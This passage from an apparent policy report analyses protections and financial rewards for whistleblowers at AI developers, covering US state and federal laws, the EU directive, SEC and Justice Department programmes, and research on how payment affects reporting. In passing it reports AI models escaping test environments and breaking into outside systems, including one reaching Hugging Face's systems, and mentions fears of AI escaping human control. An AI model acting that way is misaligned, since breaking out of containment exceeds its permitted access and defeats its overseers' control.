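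Also in 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's employee agreements. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which is not a neutral source, says the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required OpenAI's consent before employees gave confidential information to federal authorities. The firm says employees also had to waive the payments that Congress had created for whistleblowers. If that waiver had been valid, the expected reward would have been zero for everyone who signed, however generous the SEC's programme was.

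The firm says that some of its clients broke the agreements without knowing that the terms were illegal, while others refused their vested equity so they could speak freely. It gives no names or amounts. OpenAI says it has dealt with the problem, but the firm believes the threats still discourage staff. This is plausible given a March 2026 report, cited by Sayidali and colleagues, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The report found that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

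### What the laws cover

Employees of AI developers depend on state, federal and European rules. The table lists the most relevant ones, none of which provides for paying whistleblowers.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any law or regulation | A government agency or the employer | Lawsuit for retaliation |
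| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on serious safety risks at frontier developers | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority or the employer | Lawsuit, with legal costs for those who win |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A public body or the employer | Lawsuit for reinstatement and back pay |
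| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, weak security, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the Attorney General, Congress or the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | An authority or the employer, and sometimes the public | Set by each country |

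The first of these matters most at present. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that most companies developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have their headquarters in California. Employees whom no statute protects can still sue in many states if their dismissal violates a clearly established public policy. But even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will agree, so this option is a poor basis for deciding to risk one's job.

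SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects people who report some dangers that break no other law. The danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but a recruiter or an accountant who came across the same test results probably wouldn't. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on their reports. These requirements partly meet what the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter asked for, and they may reduce the doubt that anyone will act, which kept so many federal employees from reporting.

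New York has gone furthest in asking for reports. In September 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a secure, confidential portal. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, she could enforce existing laws on data security and computer hacking, among others. From 1 January 2027 she will also be able to enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly.

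These duties fall on companies, but they should also help whistleblowers. Once a developer must report a serious incident, hiding it becomes a violation, and most whistleblower laws cover reports of violations.

Not everyone who accepts New York's invitation to report is protected. A tester in San Francisco who told James about a danger that broke no law could not rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports of lawbreaking. Even if the danger was catastrophic, she probably could not rely on SB 53 either, because the only state attorney general it names is California's. She might do better to report to California's attorney general instead.

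The federal bill would remove many of these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

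Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and after 180 days she could take her case to a jury in federal court. She would be protected even if her report turned out to be wrong, as long as she reasonably believed it, and she would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. She would usually have six years to bring a claim.

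The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer must prove that it had another reason. But this protection does not cover reports of dangers that do not breach the Act, so employees in Europe face a gap similar to California's.

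### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case much like that of the engineer at the start of this reference, who expected a lawful valve to burst. A company's own safety test suggests that its new model, once a user gets round its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee then tells a government agency in confidence.

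It is doubtful whether the company has broken the law. The employee has to decide whether to report before any disaster happens, though a prosecutor might find a suitable offence after one. Because of this doubt, it was also unclear when Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025 whether she would have any recourse if the company fired her.

SB 53 has since improved her position only a little. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so she would have to argue that the attacks could kill or injure more than 50 people. She might have a better argument if the company's public statements were false in a way that SB 53 forbids, because she could then report a violation instead of a danger.

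An employee who reports test results may be disclosing a trade secret. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. LawAI's analysis implies that an employee could be both fired and sued for reporting a danger that breaks no law, even if she told only a regulator.

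Other workers already have better protection. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" without identifying a violation, railway workers can report hazardous conditions, and Illinois, like New York, protects employees in general who report dangers. The federal bill would give AI employees roughly the same right. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

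The bill's wording could still cause trouble because it covers a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, not the danger alone. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to remove this condition, which they have found in no other federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that her fear was reasonable and that the company's response was inadequate. In the hypothetical case, the company could point to its new safeguards and argue that it had responded.

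Taken literally, the condition might also fail to protect an employee who tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it, because the company would not yet have had time to respond badly. Most companies would prefer that employees report this way. A court might well protect her anyway, but she can't be sure. The condition could give companies a chance to fix problems before employees go to the government, though Gitau and colleagues see no clear advantage in it.

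Bullock and Arnold expect that, even without the condition, the bill would not protect warnings about highly speculative future harms, which include some of the fears that AI researchers voice most often. A report that a model helped a tester break into a power company's network is probably specific enough to be protected, but a warning that similar models could escape human control within ten years probably isn't, even if that danger is much larger.

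### Losses that the remedies may miss

A legal remedy helps most when it replaces what the whistleblower has lost. The federal bill provides double back pay and compensation, but it doesn't mention shares. Gitau and colleagues write that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. Sayidali and colleagues add that a court might regard the value of a private company's shares as too speculative to award, even if the company took them back as punishment.

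Compensation for cancelled shares could determine whether a fired whistleblower gains or loses money. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds vested shares worth $2 million. Her company fires her for reporting a danger and cancels the shares. She spends two years without work before she wins her case, so she loses $600,000 in salary and receives $1.2 million in double back pay. If the court also compensates her for the shares, she comes out ahead financially. If it doesn't, she has lost $2.6 million in salary and shares and received $1.2 million, which leaves her $1.4 million worse off.

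People who work in the United States on a visa may risk even more by reporting. An employer's power over their immigration status is a strong deterrent, and the bill does not explicitly restrict that power. If they had to leave the country, back pay would not make up for it.

Some of the best-placed witnesses are outside researchers whom AI developers allow to test their models before release, often under an agreement with the researchers' organisation and without paying them. These testers might discover that a company has published only its favourable results. But because they work for somebody else, the federal bill would probably not protect them against the developer. The developer can also punish them by withdrawing their access to its models, which no employment law was written to address. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a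 written agreement.

Retaliation is also hard to prove, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so they can't conclude from this case that OpenAI retaliated.

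Her colleagues don't know either, and they may conclude that people who object get punished. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the law should presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help honest whistleblowers who lack proof, but it could also encourage false reports, as protection that was easy to get did in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment.

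They also propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million. Without such a fine, a company that retaliates has to pay only what it owes the whistleblower, and a large developer could accept that cost to keep employees silent.

### When reporting can pay

No government programme yet pays people for reporting that an AI system is dangerous, so an employee of an AI developer can earn a reward only if the case also involves an offence, usually fraud.

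The SEC is the most likely source of payment. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, both of which failed several safety tests. The first tells investors that its model passed every test. The second admits the failures and releases its model anyway. An employee of the first company may have evidence of securities fraud and could qualify for an SEC award, but an employee of the second would receive nothing for reporting the same danger.

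The SEC's AI cases have had little to do with danger. Legal 500 mentions two investment advisers that settled charges of "AI washing", or exaggerating how much a company uses AI. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that the SEC under its current chairman had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026. The SEC had also cut its total whistleblower awards sharply, to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. It still lists AI among its priorities, and the time limit for bringing fraud cases runs beyond the present administration, so a report that does not lead to a case now might do so later.

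The SEC can act against a company for imposing a silencing contract. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to report a possible securities violation, and a company can break the rule just by imposing an agreement that restricts such reports. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. A whistleblower whose information led to a penalty of that size could earn 10 to 30 percent of it, or $1.8 million to $5.4 million. An AI employee could therefore, at least in principle, be paid for reporting a contract that stopped her from disclosing a danger, even though she could not be paid for reporting the danger itself. Debevoise notes that the SEC has since given these cases less priority.

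The False Claims Act gives employees another option when the government is the customer. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and falsified safety tests that the contract required, an employee might be able to sue on the government's behalf. She would need to show that the government paid because of a false claim. Showing that the model was dangerous would not be enough if it did what the contract promised.

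The Justice Department has recently added a third, narrow possibility. On 1 October 2026, Colin McDonald, who heads its new fraud division, issued Directive 26-12, which told the division's leaders to design policies that "appropriately incentivize whistleblowers" to bring credible information about fraud (Justice Department, 2026). Nineteen days later the department announced the resulting Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 when information leads to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction, a fine or an appeal. Whistleblowers can still receive a larger reward from another programme later.

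Early payment helps people who can't afford to wait years for a reward. But for a researcher with $2 million in shares, even the maximum early payment would replace only 1.5 percent of what she might lose.

An AI employee would rarely qualify for payment in any case. The eligibility rules in the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) cover only health care fraud and fraud on programmes run by eight federal bodies, such as the Department of Education and the Department of War, and not AI safety. She might qualify if her company had defrauded one of these programmes, but the payment would again be for reporting fraud.

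National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* explains that the Department of Justice has sole discretion over awards and that the Treasury has committed $25 million to the programme. That would fund about 830 to 2,500 awards if all of it were spent on them.

McDonald's directive called for incentives also for people who took part in the wrongdoing, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Announces New Directive Centralizing Corporate Enforcement*, but the new programme excludes anyone who actively participated in the fraud. An engineer who helped write a misleading test report could therefore get nothing.

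A separate scheme, described in the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, pays for information about certain kinds of corporate crime when the government succeeds in seizing assets. Debevoise points out that it rewards only information the department does not already have. This gives an employee a reason to report before her company does. The department tries to limit the damage to internal reporting by giving companies an incentive to come forward too. A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, and meets the other conditions, can expect to avoid prosecution even if the whistleblower reported to the department first.

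### Telling the public instead of a regulator

All of these payments go to people who give information to the government. An employee who publishes the same facts in a newspaper or on social media cannot claim a reward for doing so and usually has less legal protection. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover reports to the authorities and within the company. Bullock and Arnold expect the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The immunity for trade secrets requires that they be disclosed in confidence, so it would not help someone who posted them online.

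One reason for the difference is that a law protecting every public disclosure could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. LawAI also warns that publishing the details of a dangerous capability might help criminals or hostile governments copy it. A tester who gets a model to give instructions for a biological weapon can tell a regulator exactly how she did it, but she should not publish the method.

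This reasoning is weaker when the authorities have the information and do nothing. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect a public statement if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The EU directive already protects people who go public if they reported to an authority first and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

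An employee's public warning can quickly attract attention. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly and announced that he was leaving the AI industry. His allegations spread quickly on X, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and that he himself saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade.

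The warning drew reactions from a broader group of lawmakers than earlier warnings from AI employees had, and Democrats and some Republicans called for new rules. Other events also contributed to this reaction, as OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in the same week and several companies' models had recently broken into outside systems during tests. But a confidential report to a regulator could hardly have had the warning's effect, because few people would have known about it.

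An Anthropic spokesperson said in response that the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with other developers on the pace of new releases. The statement did not directly answer the accusation that the company had acted irresponsibly.

Coxon gave up his job and, he said, his career in the industry. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he also left before his equity had vested. People who leave a company normally forfeit unvested shares, whatever their reason for going, so Anthropic would not have had to threaten him or do anything unlawful for him to lose them. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already earned his shares, and OpenAI's agreements put them at risk because he would not promise to keep quiet. A ban on retaliation could help someone in Kokotajlo's position, but not someone who resigns on principle and loses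 the pay he would have earned by staying.

The federal bill would probably not have covered Coxon's warning even if Congress had passed it in time, because he made the warning in public and much of it concerned what the technology might do in the future. His main protection was that he had already decided to leave.

Kokotajlo has argued that employees need an option between silence and resignation, one that lets them keep their jobs while quietly showing regulators what they have seen. New York's portal and the reporting channels under SB 53 offer something close to this, but an employee who uses them still has to work out whether the law protects her for reporting the kind of danger she has found.

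## What the evidence predicts for employees of AI developers

No published experiment on whistleblower rewards appears to have included employees of AI developers. Any prediction of how they would respond to money therefore rests on studies of other people, mainly students, teachers and staff of companies accused of fraud.

Pollsters have asked AI workers why they keep quiet, but apparently not whether a payment would change their minds. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency poll in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept a concern about safety, capability or accuracy to themselves in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Fear of an industry blacklist was a reason for 42 percent, and fear of losing equity was a reason for 40 percent. The agency is a commercial firm, and the people it polled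 may not resemble staff at the leading developers.

The 82 percent includes anyone who has ever held back, even someone who usually speaks up. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) measured how often software practitioners spoke up, and its figures for silence are much lower. Of about 120 people who saw ethical issues in their software, 19 percent rarely or never gave more senior colleagues their opinion, and 25 percent rarely or never felt able to intervene.

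The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in several industries. According to the lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, the engineers knew and cared about the risks, but raising concerns harmed them professionally. If she is right, many of them resemble the engineer in the earlier hypothetical, whose strong moral motive to report was outweighed by what they stood to lose.

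A survey of staff at six leading developers may provide better evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit that Karl Koch founded, has been running it with Coventry University. The topics include barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use, but not rewards. Even a survey that did ask about rewards would probably recruit too few people from six companies to compare those with strong and weak moral motivation.

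### How AI developers differ from the workplaces researchers have studied

AI researchers tend to know each other, even across companies. Beri and Baker call the industry relatively tight-knit and quote former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared San Francisco to a college town for AI researchers. When Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, staff at several developers discussed his warning in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). One Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

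Close ties could make a reward either more or less harmful. In the Afghan schools, a reward reduced reporting only where most colleagues thought paid reporting was wrong, and nobody knows what AI staff think of paid reporting. But some of them evidently admire colleagues who speak out at their own expense. An employee who expects this admiration could lose it by accepting money, whereas most of the corporate fraud whistleblowers described earlier had little honour to lose. Image motivation may therefore matter more at AI developers, especially for staff with strong moral motivation. However, the employees who spoke to The Irish Times were probably more worried than average, so their views may not be typical.

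The Afghan school staff also had to name a colleague, while an employee of an AI developer would usually report a company. This should weaken the objection to taking money for hurting someone. But many of her colleagues own shares in that company, and The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year. A report that delayed the sale or lowered the price would cost those colleagues money.

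An employee who holds $2 million in shares would also lose $200,000 if her report cut the company's value by 10 percent, even if nobody retaliated. In the laboratory experiment by Butler and colleagues, employees whose teammates contributed more to their earnings were less likely to report the manager. Shared equity will probably discourage reporting in the same way, among people with both strong and weak moral motivation.

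Another difference is that AI experts disagree about what the danger is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers. Malicious use, listed first among the frequent concerns, accounted for only 10.6 percent. Most researchers were more worried about everyday uses of AI than about an apocalypse. These were AI researchers in general, so staff at the leading developers may be more alarmed.

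At an AI developer, moral motivation to report depends heavily on beliefs about the technology, which a general test of moral character would not measure. An engineer with a strong conscience may see no reason to report a model that she believes is safe, while a colleague who is no more principled thinks the same model could kill thousands of people.

Outsiders usually can't see the danger, because only the company knows that a model has failed a safety test. In the laboratory experiment, the prospect of public judgement made employees less willing to report when the public was unaware of the harm. An AI employee who expects people to dismiss her as an alarmist may react the same way.

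A tester may also not know whether a weak safeguard breaks any rule or is merely unwise, whereas an Afghan teacher could see that a colleague was absent. This doubt lowers the expected reward for someone who wants the money. It also discourages conscientious people, since federal employees who tended to doubt their proof were less likely to report.

Four AI developers told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, that their policies protect employees who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they aren't certain of a violation. But many insiders don't know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting systems, according to AIWI's appeal *Call on AI companies*. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A court can reinstate a dismissed engineer, but it is hard to prove that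 her manager has stopped giving her interesting work.

Clearer rules would reduce the doubt. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a regulator's approval before release, as aircraft makers do. An employee who saw her company using an unapproved model could then report a violation without proving that the model was dangerous. The proposal includes stronger whistleblower protection because a company could secretly use a model internally before it was approved.

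### What a reward would be worth to an AI engineer

The final difference is pay. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earned about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The average whistleblower in the False Claims Act lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied had earned about $75,000. People who report their own pay may not be typical, and engineers probably earn more than most other staff, but the gap is large enough to change what a reward can achieve.

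California's SB 53 reportedly allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Neither law is known to provide for whistleblower rewards, so the rewards below are hypothetical. They are calculated as 10 to 30 percent of the maximum fine, the same percentages as in the SEC's programme, with a one-in-ten chance of success.

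| | $1 million fine | $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the report succeeds | $100,000 to $300,000 | $60 million to $180 million |
| Expected reward | $10,000 to $30,000 | $6 million to $18 million |
| Expected reward in terms of the engineer's pay | 1 to 3 weeks | 11 to 32 years |

The expected reward from the Californian fine would hardly interest anyone who cared only about money. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she will lose her job and spend 1.1 years finding another, the average gap among the whistleblowers whom Dey and colleagues traced. Her expected loss is

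1/3 × 1.1 × $557,000 ≈ $204,000

Even if the state gave her the whole $1 million fine, a one-in-ten chance of receiving it would be worth only $100,000. For the expected reward to cover her expected loss, the fine would have to be about $7 million if she received 30 percent of it, or $20 million if she received 10 percent. A Californian case might reach these amounts if the company committed several violations, but a single violation could not.

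If a state copied the SEC's $1 million threshold, an employee who reported a single violation would receive nothing. The threshold might also discourage unpaid reports, as one did in the experiment by Berger and colleagues.

With the European fine, however, the expected reward is $6 million, about 30 times the engineer's expected loss, and would tempt almost anyone. It might not be enough for the most sought-after researchers. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, and very few people receive such offers.

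These amounts also make it risky to apply results from ordinary workers to AI staff. The $200,000 that would have persuaded most of the reluctant participants in Iwasaki's survey is more than three and a half years' pay for someone who earns $55,000 a year, but the engineer earns it in a little over four months. A reward worth the same number of years' pay to her would be about $2 million.

### Predicted effects on staff with strong and weak moral motivation

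The table gives the most likely effect of four policies, compared with no policy, on employees who have seen something they could report.

| Policy | Strong moral motivation | Weak moral motivation | Main finding behind the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a $1 million fine | Little change, or fewer reports | Little change | A small reward reduced reporting in Afghan schools when colleagues could suffer |
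| Share of a $600 million fine | Probably more reports | Many more reports | False Claims Act lawsuits increased when courts raised rewards |
| Compensation for lost pay and equity | More reports | Little change | Safety complaints increased when unemployment benefits rose |
| A regulator that acts on reports | More reports | Little change without a reward | Afghan school staff and German students reported more when punishment was possible or severe |

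Predictions about large rewards are most reliable for people with weak moral motivation, because theory, laboratory experiments and court records all indicate that they respond to money. For people with strong moral motivation, the predictions assume that the money's incentive outweighs any moral motivation it crowds out. Some of them may refuse to accept any amount of money for reporting, though they could still report and decline the reward.

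The prediction about compensation relies more on theory, because nobody measured the moral motivation of the workers who complained about safety. Compensation will have little effect on people who keep quiet out of loyalty or because they think the model is safe.

The effects of intermediate rewards are the hardest to predict. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a reward is most likely to backfire when it roughly makes up for what a person loses by doing a good deed. If the engineer is out of work for 1.1 years, she loses about $610,000, about as much as a reward of 30 percent of a $2 million fine. Two violations in California could lead to such a fine, so rewards based on SB 53 could easily fall in the range where backfiring is most likely. A 2022 study of recycling by Wollbrant and colleagues, which Iwasaki cites, also suggests that crowding out is strongest for intermediate rewards, but this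 is only weak support because recycling is a small burden and harms nobody.

### Proposals for paying or compensating AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction. They suggest a higher percentage than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the fines are large enough to make up for the careers whistleblowers may lose. They would keep the reward below the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could profit from a staged violation. For example, a $1 million fine and a $1.5 million reward would leave them $500,000 to share.

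Beri and Baker base their case for high rewards on Givati's result that the best reward rises with the gain from breaking the law and the harm that whistleblowers suffer. Both are probably large in AI. But in Givati's model, the best reward falls to zero once that harm becomes too great. This limit, which Beri and Baker don't mention in their recommendation, is a reason to strengthen protection first.

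The size of the fine matters more than the whistleblower's percentage. In the example, doubling the share of a $1 million fine from 30 to 60 percent adds $30,000 to the expected reward, while raising the fine to $20 million at the same 30 percent share adds $570,000. A reward programme attached to small fines would persuade few people to report, but it would still cost money to run and risk crowding out moral motivation.

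Beri and Baker also warn that companies may resist other rules, such as audits, if governments suddenly introduce very high fines and rewards. They suggest starting slowly, for example by covering a few laws at first and adding others later. Starting with a few laws is safer than starting with small payments, which could put off conscientious staff before they grew large enough to attract anyone else.

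They also suggest that rewards might exclude people who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, such as auditors. At AI developers, this could exclude safety testers, who are paid to find dangers but not to report their employer to the government. They are also the people most likely to have good evidence, so excluding them would probably be a mistake.

Rewards are easier to apply to chip smuggling than to unsafe models. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, and smugglers have taken some to China. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could bring such cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions. An employee with shipping records may be able to show that a particular delivery was illegal, which is much simpler than showing that a safety test was inadequate.

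The people with these records probably work mostly for chip distributors, freight companies and data centres. Many would have less to lose than an AI engineer, so a smaller reward might persuade them. For those who live abroad, Beri and Baker propose S visas, which the United States grants to people who help investigators. Payment also has less moral motivation to crowd out if export offences arouse less outrage than dangerous products. But such a reward would not help an employee whose company had bought its chips legally and was about to release a dangerous model.

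Ganz and Koch focus on compensating whistleblowers for their losses. They want companies that retaliate to pay for lost equity, lost earnings, suffering and legal fees, and ideally to pay double back pay. They think courts would probably already award compensation for lost equity, but they want lawmakers to make this certain. Under their proposal, an employee who lost her case would not have to pay the company's legal fees.

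The size of the award depends heavily on whether it includes equity. Suppose half of the engineer's pay is equity and she is out of work for 1.1 years, losing about $610,000 in total. If the court doubles only her lost salary, she gets about $610,000, which just replaces the pay she lost. If it also doubles her lost equity, she gets about $1.2 million.

But if she has only an even chance of winning her case, the doubled award is worth about $610,000 to her once the company dismisses her. That equals her loss from the dismissal, so doubling the award makes up for the risk of losing the case. Before she reports, when she thinks there is a one-in-three chance of dismissal, the promise of this award is worth about $204,000 to her, while the reward from the $1 million fine was worth at most $30,000.

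Like higher unemployment benefits, compensation gives people little reason to doubt a whistleblower's motives, so it shouldn't crowd out much moral motivation. Its main weakness is that she may go without her salary for years before she wins her case. AIWI's grants towards whistleblowers' legal defence could help with this, and Ganz and Koch want courts to be able to stop retaliation before the case is over.

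Compensation would still not persuade an employee who doesn't care about the danger, and some who do care would not find it enough. Iwasaki cites interviews by Justin Evans and colleagues with people who used the SEC's programme and with their lawyers, in which anonymity, protection and rewards were all fundamental incentives. People who had chosen a programme that pays were probably more interested in money than most, but some of them might not report to a government that offered only compensation.

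### Objections to rewards

Critics worry that large rewards would attract false reports. Beri and Baker, following Givati, reply that how often false reports succeed matters more than how many there are. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, so an agency can evidently receive many unhelpful tips without paying for them.

Sorting reports takes time. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to sort tips, which means 500 to 830 tips per employee each year, or two to three every working day. An AI regulator might need weeks to check a single claim that a model can help someone build a weapon, because it would have to repeat the tests. Many of the wrong reports would come from honest people who had misread a result. Ganz and Koch therefore want the agencies that receive reports to have technical experts, and Beri and Baker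 suggest an advice service to help employees judge whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

Companies also fear that whistleblowers will leak their secrets. LawAI suggests that the government set up an official channel run by people experienced in handling sensitive information, and notes that companies would worry less if the law protected only reports made through this channel. A reward could help by giving employees a reason to go to the government instead of the press. But it would also give them a reason to copy as many files as possible to strengthen their claim, and a stolen copy of a model could do more damage than the violation itself. The agency could reduce this risk by asking whistleblowers to tell its inspectors where to find the evidence, and by refusing to pay for a copy of the model.

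However, if the law protected only reports made through an official channel, an employee whose report was ignored by the agency couldn't take it elsewhere without risking her job. Ganz and Koch accept a similar limit for practical reasons. They note that international best practice protects public warnings about urgent or grave dangers, but they don't recommend such protection for American laws because it would be unprecedented there.

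Rewards could also make colleagues distrust each other. AI staff seem to discuss their worries more freely in private chats than in meetings, and these chats may help them work out whether a danger is real. The SEC pays only for original information, so under a similar rule, each person in a chat would have a reason to report first if a report could earn $60 million. People might then stop sharing what they know, even with colleagues who would have reported the danger without a reward.

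After appeals-court rulings raised rewards under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers were no less likely to report internally first. This is the best evidence against the concern that rewards discourage internal reporting, but it covers only formal reports, and nobody measured what happened to private conversations. The rulings also only raised an existing reward, while an AI programme would introduce a new one.

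Finally, a company can try to discredit a paid whistleblower by saying she reported for the money. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect whistleblowers whatever their motive, which would stop employers from using this argument to defeat a retaliation claim, though the public could still believe it.

How much an employee's motives matter depends on what she reports. If she gives a regulator the results of a failed safety test, experts can repeat the test, so her motives hardly matter. If she warns that AI may escape human control within ten years, nobody can check the claim, so listeners will judge it partly by what she stands to gain or lose. Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he left Anthropic, which made it hard to accuse him of speaking out for money. A reward would have weakened that evidence of sincerity, though existing American programmes would not have paid him for a public warning.
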